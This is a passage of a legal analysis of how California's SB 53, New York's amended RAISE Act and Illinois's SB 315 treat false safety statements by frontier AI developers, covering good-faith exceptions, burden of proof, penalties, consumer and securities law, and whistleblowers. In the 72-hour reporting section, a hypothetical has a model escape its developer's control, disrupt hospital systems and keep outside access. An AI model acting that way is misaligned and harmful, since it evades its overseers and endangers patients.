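A developer might argue that it tested its model as thoroughly as its competitors test theirs. That would count in its favor but would not be conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug operators had not yet adopted radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution, and a court could say the same about tests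 of AI models.

### Who has to prove good faith

SB 53 does not specify whether the developer must prove that it qualifies for the exception or the state must prove that it doesn't. In an ordinary California civil case, the side with the burden of proof must show that its version is more likely than not. *Evidence Code Section 500* (California Code, 2024) requires each party to prove the facts essential to the claim or defense it asserts. That rule doesn't settle who has the burden under SB 53, because carelessness could be part of the state's claim, or care could be the developer's defense.

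The strongest authority favors the state. In *Simpson Strong-Tie Co. v. Gore* (2010), a Supreme Court of California case, a maker of galvanized screws sued a lawyer for defamation over a newspaper advertisement. The advertisement told owners of wood decks that they might have legal claims if their decks contained the company's screws. The lawyer asked the court to throw out the suit under a statute that protects speech on public issues. The company replied that its suit fell within an exception for commercial speech.

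The justices held that the company had to prove the exception applied. They relied on a "longstanding" principle that whoever claims an exception to a statute must prove it. They rejected the company's argument that section 500 had abolished this principle. Courts could depart from the principle only for compelling reasons.

The exception in *Simpson* began "Section 425.16 does not apply to", and SB 53's begins similarly, with "This subdivision does not apply to". The justices also noted that courts should read the exceptions to the speech statute narrowly. Reading SB 53's exception narrowly would fit the legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally.

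Developers would argue that the burden of proof falls on the state, because *California Evidence Code Section 520-523* (2009) puts it on a party that accuses someone of wrongdoing or of failing to take the required care. They could also point out that SB 53 does not expressly require the person who claims an exception to prove it, as some other California laws do. *Health & Safety Code § 111850* (2019) includes that requirement for cases where the state alleges a violation, and *Financial Code § 14207* (2025) has a similar rule.

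A developer could also cite the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It paraphrased the exception as clarifying that a "materially false or misleading statement" does not include one that was reasonable and made in good faith. On that reading, the exception is part of the definition of a violation, and the state has to prove every part of a violation.

These arguments seem weaker than *Simpson*. The legislature enacted a separate exception, regardless of how the committee paraphrased it, and the statute in *Simpson* didn't expressly assign the burden either. A court will probably require the developer to prove both good faith and reasonableness.

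Even if the state had the burden, a developer could not stay silent. In *DC Media Capital, LLC v. Imagine Fulfillment Servs., LLC* (2013), the California Court of Appeal cited *Wolf v. Superior Court* (2003) for the rule that a defendant must come forward with evidence that only it has, even on a point the other side has to prove. Often only the developer will know what tests it ran and how its staff interpreted the results.

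The burden of proof would matter most when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the side that has it would lose. This could happen if the developer had lost the logs of its biology trial and two credible engineers remembered the result differently.

### Two models from securities law

Securities law has more detailed rules about honest mistakes. They don't bind a California court interpreting SB 53, but lawyers on both sides are likely to cite them.

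The federal Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts. A company can qualify by identifying the statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, the company is protected unless the investor who sues proves that an executive officer made or approved the statement while actually knowing it was false or misleading.

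This safe harbor protects forecasts much more than SB 53 does, because a company can qualify without showing that its forecast was reasonable. Most appeals courts that have considered the question treat the two routes as alternatives, so good warnings can protect a forecast that the company's executives did not believe. For example, a developer that predicted its filter would block 99% of dangerous requests might escape liability by warning that attackers could find new ways around the filter. Under SB 53, the warning would be only one of the circumstances considered, and it wouldn't help a developer that disbelieved its own forecast.

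In other ways the 1995 Act's safe harbor is narrower than SB 53's exception. It doesn't cover statements about past or present facts, such as the results of a biology trial, while SB 53's exception covers statements of every kind. The safe harbor also applies only to private lawsuits, while SB 53's exception applies when the attorney general sues. The difference is a little smaller than this suggests, because an investor who sues for securities fraud over a past or present fact must still prove that the company lied or was at least reckless.

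A company can also check before it speaks whether it has included the warnings the 1995 Act calls for, although courts sometimes disagree about whether warnings are meaningful. SB 53 has no comparable checklist. A developer can prepare its evidence in advance, but it will know for certain whether its statement was reasonable only if a court decides.

The other model concerns opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a company that provided pharmacy services to nursing homes had told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, which can make a company liable for a false statement in a registration statement even if the company was honest and careful.

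The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Justice Kagan gave the example of a company that states, "We believe our conduct is lawful", without having consulted a lawyer. A reasonable investor would assume the company had consulted one. The company does not have to mention every fact that weighs against its opinion, because investors understand that an opinion may rest on conflicting evidence.

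*Omnicare* would be most useful in deciding whether a developer's opinion was misleading, before the good-faith exception is considered. Suppose a developer writes, "We believe this model is safe to release, although we have not finished testing it." If it sincerely believes this and has no undisclosed evidence of danger, the sentence probably doesn't mislead anyone about the basis for that belief, so the developer wouldn't need to prove that the belief was reasonable. If it left out the second half of the sentence, readers would assume that the tests were complete. The opinion would then be a half-truth, and the developer would have trouble showing that its belief was reasonable.

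SB 53 excuses more errors of plain fact than section 11 does. If a developer reports that its model failed two of 40 safety tests when it actually failed nine, the exception can excuse an honest counting error that survived careful checking. Under section 11, a company's honesty and care would be no defense to a material error of that kind. Adding "we believe" would not turn the number into an opinion, since the justices recognized that a sentence framed as an opinion can contain a false statement of fact.

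### What the exception does not cover

The exception applies only to "this subdivision", so it does not cover the duty to comply with the framework or the duty to publish transparency reports, which are in other subdivisions. A developer can therefore be excused for a false statement and still have violated its duty to comply. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The laboratory tests last year's model by mistake and sends back a convincing report that names the new one. The developer checks the report with reasonable care, finds nothing wrong and announces that the new model has passed. The exception should excuse the false announcement, but the developer has still broken its framework because nobody tested the new model.

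Developers can reduce this risk when they write their frameworks. If a company promises to "make reasonable efforts" to have each model tested, its duty to comply requires only reasonable efforts. In the laboratory example, that company would probably have kept its promise.

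## How do New York's rules differ from California's?

New York's false-statement rule now has almost the same wording as California's, but the legislature first passed a quite different one. Under the original *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, a large developer "shall not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding documents "produced pursuant to this section".

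The March 2026 amendment (S8828/A9449, Chapter 96 of 2026) repealed that sentence. The replacement bars any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk (New York State Senate, 2026). It also bars a large frontier developer from making one about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

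When Hochul signed the original bill, she objected in a memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her complaint was about the bill as a whole. New York probably adopted the new false-statement rule along with the rest of California's text, not because anyone in Albany had objected to the old rule.

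### From knowledge to reasonable good faith

Under New York's original rule, the attorney general would have had to prove that a developer knew its statement was false or misleading. The amendment means that an honest but careless developer can break the law, as in California.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can carry out cyberattacks. An engineer swaps two columns in a spreadsheet, so the system card reports that 12% of the attacks succeeded when 88% did. Nobody compares the card with the data. The developer would not have violated the original rule, because nobody knew about the mistake. It would violate the amended rule, because a careful developer would have checked. The amendment made this rule much stricter, although it weakened most of the act and cut its maximum penalties.

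Who has to prove good faith is less clear in New York than in California, because *Simpson* does not bind New York's courts. In *People v. Kohut* (1972), New York's highest court said that prosecutors generally have to rule out an exception in the statute that defines the crime, while the defendant has to raise one found elsewhere. A developer sued for a civil penalty could cite *Kohut*, even though the suit is not a prosecution, because the good-faith exception is in the same subdivision as the ban. The attorney general would reply that only the developer knows how it arrived at its statement.

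The amendment also removed two provisions that would have supplied some of the best evidence of whether developers' statements were true. The original act required developers to record the specific tests they ran and the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. It also let the attorney general demand a developer's safety protocol, with redactions only where federal law required them. The amended act has neither provision and, like California's, doesn't require developers to keep the data behind their claims.

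The original RAISE Act also barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That standard has been removed, so New York now depends as much as California on the accuracy of what developers choose to tell it.

### From documents to statements, and from omissions to none

The original rule banned lying both in official documents and *regarding* them, so a chief executive who knowingly misdescribed her company's safety protocol on a podcast would have violated it. The rule might not have applied if she had lied on the same podcast about a new model's knowledge of virology and no required document discussed that subject. The amended rule covers both lies because it depends on what the statement is about. It is therefore stricter on this point too, though less so than it first appears.

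The change also loosened the rule for some incident reports. The original required developers to report events such as the theft or escape of a model's weights if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These reports were among the act's required documents, so a knowing lie in one was illegal whatever its subject. If a developer now reports a theft of weights that led to an injury, but lies about the discovery date to hide a missed deadline, it could argue that the date has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The state could answer that responding to thefts is part of managing that risk, or that a false report is not a "compliant document", but it would not have needed either argument under the original.

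In a smaller change, the amended RAISE Act prohibits a false statement only if it is material. The original put "materially" before "misleading" but not before "false", so a developer could break the rule by knowingly making even an unimportant false statement.

The amendment loosened the rule most obviously by removing the word "omissions". A half-truth still breaks the rule because it makes a statement misleading, but pure silence probably doesn't, for the reasons the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Macquarie*. Suppose a developer discovers that users can cheaply remove its model's safeguards, and knowingly leaves this out of an otherwise fair document. Under the original rule, the attorney general would have had a good argument that this was a misleading omission. Under the amended rule, she would have to find a sentence in the document that the missing fact makes misleading.

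The state can still act against a developer that leaves out something the act requires, because failing to publish a compliant document is a separate violation with no good-faith exception. New York's version of that duty is also more demanding than California's. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" the ten topics, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The two frameworks cover the same topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but the difference in wording could matter to a company that prefers to be vague. For example, "We protect model weights with appropriate safeguards" arguably describes an approach, but it gives no detail. Since a developer will probably publish one framework for both states, New York's wording may set the standard for both.

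### Which companies the rule binds

The original rule bound only "large developers", those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. The first part of the amended rule binds every frontier developer, whatever its size. A summary in the National Law Review obscures this by describing the final act as applying to developers above a certain annual revenue. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly describes two tiers of requirements.

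New York's broader coverage has little practical effect for now because, as in California, the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the act only from large frontier developers. The original act also authorized injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, but the amended section on violations lists only penalties. The attorney general might still get an injunction under Executive Law section 63(12), a general New York statute against repeated fraud or illegality in business.

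The amendment also excluded some models. The original act counted a smaller model as a frontier model if a developer had spent more than $5 million on computing power to make it by *distillation*, which means training it with the help of a larger frontier model or that model's outputs. The amended act has no such provision, so a developer could now exaggerate the safety of a capable distilled model without violating the rule, as long as the model's own training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

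New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It covers a San Francisco company's public chatbot if New Yorkers can use it, but may not cover a model the company uses only in its California offices.

### The same words in a different statute

A New York court could read the shared wording more narrowly than a California court, because New York's amended act lacks California's instruction to construe the law liberally. But the New York act's findings repeat California's aim of giving "the government and the public" accurate information, and the attorney general could cite them in arguing for a broader reading.

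New York's act also has no whistleblower section, which is a weakness in a law about false statements. But Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. In September 2026 the attorney general's office also publicized a portal for tech workers who know of dangerous or illegal AI development, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

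### An office that can make rules

The largest remaining difference is that New York has a new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), that can adopt regulations to implement the act "as needed". DIGIT is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. It can consider requiring developers to report or publish more information, including what they learn after an incident. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power.

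DIGIT can't remove the good-faith exception or extend the penalties to smaller companies, because those limits are in the statute. But it could make false statements easier to identify. For example, it could require every summary of a risk assessment to give the number of tests the developer ran and the number the model failed. A developer that left out a failed test would then have to report a wrong number, and the state would no longer need to argue that the summary was misleading as a whole. DIGIT might also describe the records that a careful developer keeps, which would give courts a starting point for judging what was reasonable.

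DIGIT had not visibly begun to do this by late 2026. On September 21, Hochul announced the appointment of its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who was previously head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Neither Spangler nor Bot Mutiny mentions a proposed regulation. New York agencies normally have to take public comments for at least 60 days before they adopt a rule. If DIGIT first proposed one in December, it could not adopt it before the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless it used emergency procedures.

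On November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. A proposed successor to the act would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors and might limit developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). But the legislature's next regular session begins in January, so the March text will probably take effect unchanged.

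DIGIT must also agree before large developers can send their internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months. Under California's law, developers don't need the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

### A second rule about false information

New York also requires each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

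False information in this statement can lead to a daily fine, with no good-faith exception. If a clerk accidentally leaves out a fund that owns 6% of the company, the statement is false even if the clerk was careful. DIGIT can impose the fine after a hearing, without going to court.

This strictness is easier to defend for statements about ownership than for claims about catastrophic risk, because a company can usually find out who owns it. The fine also grows each day that the developer "fails to correct false information", so an honest company can limit it by fixing the mistake quickly. The act doesn't specify whether the fine covers days before the company discovered the error.

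### Can a 72-hour report be wrong in good faith?

New York requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. A company reporting this early may not yet know what its model did, and some of what it reports may turn out to be wrong.

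Hochul anticipated a version of this problem. Her signing memorandum, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would have let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge in an incident report when an unrelated company had modified its model. The amendment omitted that language, but the act doesn't stop a developer from describing those limits.

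The good-faith exception answers most of the worry about mistakes in rushed reports, assuming that the false-statement rule covers confidential reports at all. A court would consider the 72-hour deadline when judging whether a statement was reasonable. The report can also be brief. DIGIT's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

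Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. Two days later the developer reports that the model affected one hospital and no longer has access to any outside system. A week later the developer learns that the model had affected four hospitals and still had access to one of them at the time of the report. If every log available on the second day pointed to a single hospital, the exception should excuse the mistake about the number of hospitals. It probably won't excuse the mistake about access if an engineer had revoked the model's passwords but nobody had checked whether this worked. In the same time, the developer could truthfully have written, "We have revoked the model's passwords and are checking whether it still has access."

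The good-faith exception is less helpful after the first report. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but the act does not clearly require it to correct a mistake. If the developer learns that its account was wrong and still repeats it to journalists, it makes a new false statement and can't claim good faith. If it says nothing, the state may keep an incorrect report, and the public can't notice the error because incident reports are exempt from New York's public-records law.

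Other states might notice if a developer corrected its account only in California. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York could then compare its 72-hour report with the one California received up to 12 days later. Differences between the two would be normal, but the developer would have to explain why it had not corrected its account in New York too.

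The exception also doesn't apply to late reports. A developer that honestly fails to recognize an incident violates the reporting duty if the facts it had were enough for a reasonable person to recognize one.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's and New York's false-statement rule and good-faith exception almost word for word. Its penalties match New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

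| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | Forbidden for all frontier developers | Same | Same |
| Such statements about following the framework | Forbidden for large frontier developers | Same | Same |
| Good-faith exception | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Same | Same |
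| Companies that can face a civil penalty for a false statement | Large frontier developers | Same | Same |
| General deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Main start dates | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, for ownership statements; January 1, 2028, for frameworks and audits |

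The audit could make the Illinois rule much easier to enforce. Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied with the requirements of this Section". The false-statement rule is in the same section, so the audit should cover the truth of the developer's claims as well as its procedures.

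The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer may make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

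These audits could also affect cases in California and New York, because developers generally publish one system card for the whole country. If an Illinois auditor found that the card overstated how well a safeguard worked, a developer that then repeated the claim in either state would struggle to show good faith.

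## What can a false statement cost a developer?

In California, a large frontier developer that makes a forbidden statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the limit will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are tiny for the companies that would pay them, but the same false claim could cost them much more under consumer-protection or securities law.

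### The penalties in the two acts

Section 22757.15, in the text that AGORA reproduces, makes the size of the penalty depend on "the severity of the violation" but doesn't define severity. A judge would probably consider how dangerous the concealed fact was and whether the company lied or was careless. A developer that hid its model's ability to design nerve agents should pay far more than one that falsely claimed to have finished its annual framework review on time.

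Both states started with limits ten times as high:

| | Earlier limit | Current limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| New York, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| New York, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

California's penalty cut and good-faith exception were both concessions made to the bill's opponents in September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York cut its penalties in the amendments that Hochul had made a condition of signing, and Morrison Foerster describes the cut as bringing them closer to California's. Neither explanation is about how large a penalty must be to deter a company with billions in revenue.

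The September amendments also removed California's $10,000 cap on penalties for unknowing violations that created no serious risk, so an honest but careless developer can now face a penalty of up to $1 million. A judge would presumably set a low penalty for an honest developer, but the act no longer requires it.

### Who can sue, and whom

Only California's attorney general can sue for the SB 53 penalty, which excludes district attorneys, competitors, customers and people the model injured. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but cannot fine anyone over them. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's act expressly rules out private lawsuits.

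The penalty section also doesn't mention injunctions. Under SB 53 alone, the attorney general can seek a penalty for a false claim but has no clear way to make the developer correct it.

The section applies only to large frontier developers, and the law firm O'Melveny reads it the same way. A summary by Regulatory Oversight (2025) leaves out this limit and refers to penalties for "companies" in general.

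The state can also sue a smaller developer under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids any "unlawful" business practice. Courts let plaintiffs use the UCL to enforce other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the Supreme Court of California allowed a UCL suit over violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed private individuals' right to sue under that law.

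The smaller developer would probably lose the argument that the legislature chose to spare companies of its size. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the same court held that another statute blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 forbids the conduct, and its section 5(c) preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". Under the UCL, the developer could owe at most $2,500 per violation.

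### How many violations are in one false sentence?

Suppose a large developer writes in a system card that its filter blocked 97% of requests for help with biological weapons, when the true figure was 61%. It repeats the sentence in a blog post and its chief executive repeats it on a podcast. The card stays online for 240 days, and 50,000 people read it. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so the maximum penalty depends heavily on the method a court chooses:

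| Method | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole episode | 1 | $1 million |
| One for each time the developer made the statement | 3 | $3 million |
| One for each day the card was online | 240 | $240 million |
| One for each reader of the card | 50,000 | $50 billion |

The text best supports counting each time the developer made the statement, because the act penalizes a developer that "makes a statement". The developer could argue that a card and a blog post published on the same morning from the same draft are one statement. That argument would be weaker for the podcast, because the executive chose to make the claim again.

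Counting violations by day has less support, because California's legislature usually says so when it wants a daily penalty. Section 17207 of the Business and Professions Code, for example, treats each day of a continuing breach of an Unfair Competition Law injunction as a separate violation. New York's act sets a fine of $1,000 a day for operating without a current ownership statement, but it sets no daily fine for false safety claims.

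The state could cite *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), in which the California Court of Appeal upheld a penalty of about $6.8 million for misleading price comparisons on a shopping website, after the trial judge had counted violations by day. But the statutes in that case capped penalties at $2,500 per violation, so daily counting produced a moderate total. With a limit of $1 million, daily counting would soon conflict with the constitutional ban on excessive fines, and counting by reader would do so even sooner. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2005), the Supreme Court of California told judges to compare a fine with the defendant's culpability, the harm, the penalties in similar statutes and the defendant's ability to pay.

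Fortune reported that the penalty could depend on the "duration" of a violation as well as its severity. The act mentions only severity, but a judge could reasonably treat duration as part of it, since a developer that corrects its card within a week does less harm than one that leaves the card up for eight months after an employee points out the error.

One false statement might also breach several duties. If the system card doubles as the transparency report, a false result in it may breach the duty to publish a compliant report and, if the framework promised accurate reporting, the duty to follow the framework. The state could then seek three penalties totaling $3 million for the card alone, though a judge might refuse to impose all three for what is essentially one wrong.

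Under New York's two-tier limit, a "subsequent" violation could mean any later violation or only one that follows a court judgment. The maximum total penalty for the developer's three statements would be $7 million under the first reading and $3 million under the second.

The attorney general may also have little time to act. SB 53 sets no deadline for a lawsuit, and section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty. If a court counted that year from the day of publication, a developer that concealed a bad test result for 13 months could escape the SB 53 penalty. The deadline under the UCL is four years.

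### How large is $1 million to a developer?

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the year's revenue, or about 17.5 hours of revenue. New York's $3 million penalty is 0.6%, or a little over two days of revenue.

The leading developers are much larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg's figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million about every 24 minutes. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 0.006% of that quarter's revenue, or 0.0015% of annual revenue at the same rate. To collect 0.2% of that annual revenue, the state would have to prove about 134 violations and win the maximum for each.

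Even the earlier limits would have been modest for a company of Anthropic's size. New York's earlier $30 million limit is about four hours of Anthropic's revenue. SB 1047 based its penalties on a model's computing cost, so they would have grown as developers trained larger models. SB 53's limit stays at $1 million unless the legislature raises it.

A judgment could still hurt a developer more than the fine would. Customers might doubt its other claims, and documents that came out at trial could help investors or other states bring their own cases.

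### Penalties and orders under the UCL

The UCL also forbids "fraudulent" practices, meaning those likely to deceive the public. This ban doesn't depend on SB 53 or its definition of catastrophic risk. The California Attorney General used the UCL against OpenAI in November 2026.

Section 17206 allows up to $2,500 per UCL violation. SB 53's limit is 400 times higher, but courts sometimes find a great many UCL violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a false claim about a chatbot's safeguards reached 200,000 Californians and a court counted each person as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $500 million, and even 5% of that would be $25 million.

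The state often adds a claim under section 17500, the False Advertising Law, which carries its own penalty of up to $2,500. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*, a suit against Hyundai and Kia, combines the two laws. Section 17500 applies only to statements meant to sell something, so it is more likely to cover a product page than a research paper.

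A developer also can't always rely on SB 53's good-faith exception under the UCL. The exception applies if the state sues for an "unlawful" practice based on SB 53's false-statement rule, because an excused statement doesn't break that rule. But if the state sues for a fraudulent practice, it must prove only that the statement was likely to deceive, not that the company was careless or meant to deceive anyone. The exception doesn't protect the developer from that claim, because it removes the statement from one subdivision of SB 53 without clearly permitting it under other laws, as *Cel-Tech* requires. The developer's honesty and care would mainly affect the size of the penalty.

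Injunctions may matter more than financial penalties. A court can order a developer to stop making a claim, publish a correction or change how it checks its system cards. A developer that intentionally disobeys the injunction can owe up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, and the court can also hold it in contempt. Courts can also order restitution of money that customers paid because of the deception.

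More people can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. District attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can seek civil penalties. Private plaintiffs can't, but they can seek an injunction or restitution if they lost money or property because of the violation. A hospital that bought access to a model because of a false claim about its safeguards might recover the subscription fee, but not damages for any harm the model caused.

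Advocacy groups have tried this private route. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups open their argument by quoting executives' warnings about catastrophe and agreeing with them, rather than by claiming that the companies hid the danger.

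The nonprofits will have to show that they lost money or property themselves. *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) may help them, because the Supreme Court of California held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The organization can't count time spent on the lawsuit.

Other states have their own consumer laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The suit also differs from SB 53 in naming Altman personally, since SB 53's penalties apply only to the company.

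### What investors could recover

Securities law lets investors in both private and public companies recover money they lost because the company deceived them. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Theranos, a private blood-testing company, of raising more than $700 million with false claims about its technology. A company that sells shares to the public faces stricter rules and many more potential plaintiffs.

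The leading example among AI developers is Anthropic, whose *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, describes a planned share sale and Nasdaq listing. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned in a second amendment, of November 10, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Such a warning is a statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53, and it is also part of a document on which investors can sue.

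Investors would sue under section 11 of the Securities Act, the strict rule at issue in *Omnicare*. Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $60 each. Its registration statement claims that outside experts tested every model before release, when they had tested only half of them. The truth comes out and the price falls to $45. Buyers who still hold their shares could claim up to $15 a share, or $1.5 billion in total. The company could reduce this sum by proving that something else, such as a market-wide drop, caused part of the fall. The full $1.5 billion is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

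Directors, the underwriting banks and the officers who signed the registration statement can also be liable, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts doesn't protect any of them, because it excludes initial public offerings.

Once a developer's shares are trading, investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 over false statements, including those made outside its securities filings. A system card might be grounds for such a suit even though its main readers are researchers and customers. In *In re Carter-Wallace Securities Litigation* (1998), a federal appeals court held that detailed drug advertisements in medical journals could support a securities suit, because market analysts might use them to value the company. Analysts could use a system card the same way, since a model that fails its safety tests may reach the market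 late.

Rule 10b-5 is harder to use than section 11. Besides proving a lie or recklessness, investors must show that the truth lowered the share price when it emerged. An honest but careless error in a system card could therefore violate SB 53 without giving investors a case. Investors could also have a case over a false claim that doesn't violate SB 53, because they may care about claims that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

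The government can sue without waiting for investors to do so. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. According to the SEC, Boeing assured the public after a fatal crash that the airplane was safe, although an internal review had found a continuing safety problem. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges.

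New York's attorney general can use the Martin Act, a state securities law that doesn't require proof of intent, but she has to prove that a statement would have misled a reasonable investor. In 2019 her office lost a Martin Act trial against ExxonMobil over how the company described its planning for the costs of climate regulation. A claim about how a developer manages catastrophic risk could be just as hard to prove false, since it also concerns internal procedures that outsiders see only in part.

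### How whistleblowers raise the chance of detection

A developer faces these costs only if someone discovers the falsehood. If the state detected one false statement in 20 and always won the maximum penalty, a developer would pay an average of $50,000 per false statement under SB 53. If it detected half of them, the average would be $500,000. The people who ran a test are the most likely to notice that its result is false.

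SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act or use a contract to stop them from doing so. They need only reasonable cause to suspect a violation, so a biologist who sees that a system card misstates her results can report it even if the model is harmless.

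SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers or a colleague with power to investigate, but not one who goes to a journalist. The attorney general's office is also trying to get better at evaluating the reports it receives, and planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

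If the developer fires the biologist, she must show that her report contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. She can ask for a quick court order to protect her job, and the order stays in force during an appeal. This part of the act provides only for injunctions and attorneys' fees, as Regulatory Oversight says, but she can also seek damages under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law.

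Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection. They removed contractors, which is a serious gap if a developer hires outside specialists to run its most dangerous tests. A press officer who notices a false claim isn't a covered employee either, because assessing risk isn't her job. Section 1102.5 still protects her if she reports a suspected violation to the state, so "illusion" goes too far in her case.

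Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. They must share the reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally. These reports make the good-faith exception harder to use, because a company whose board has read that a figure in a system card is wrong can hardly repeat the figure and claim it had no reason to doubt it.

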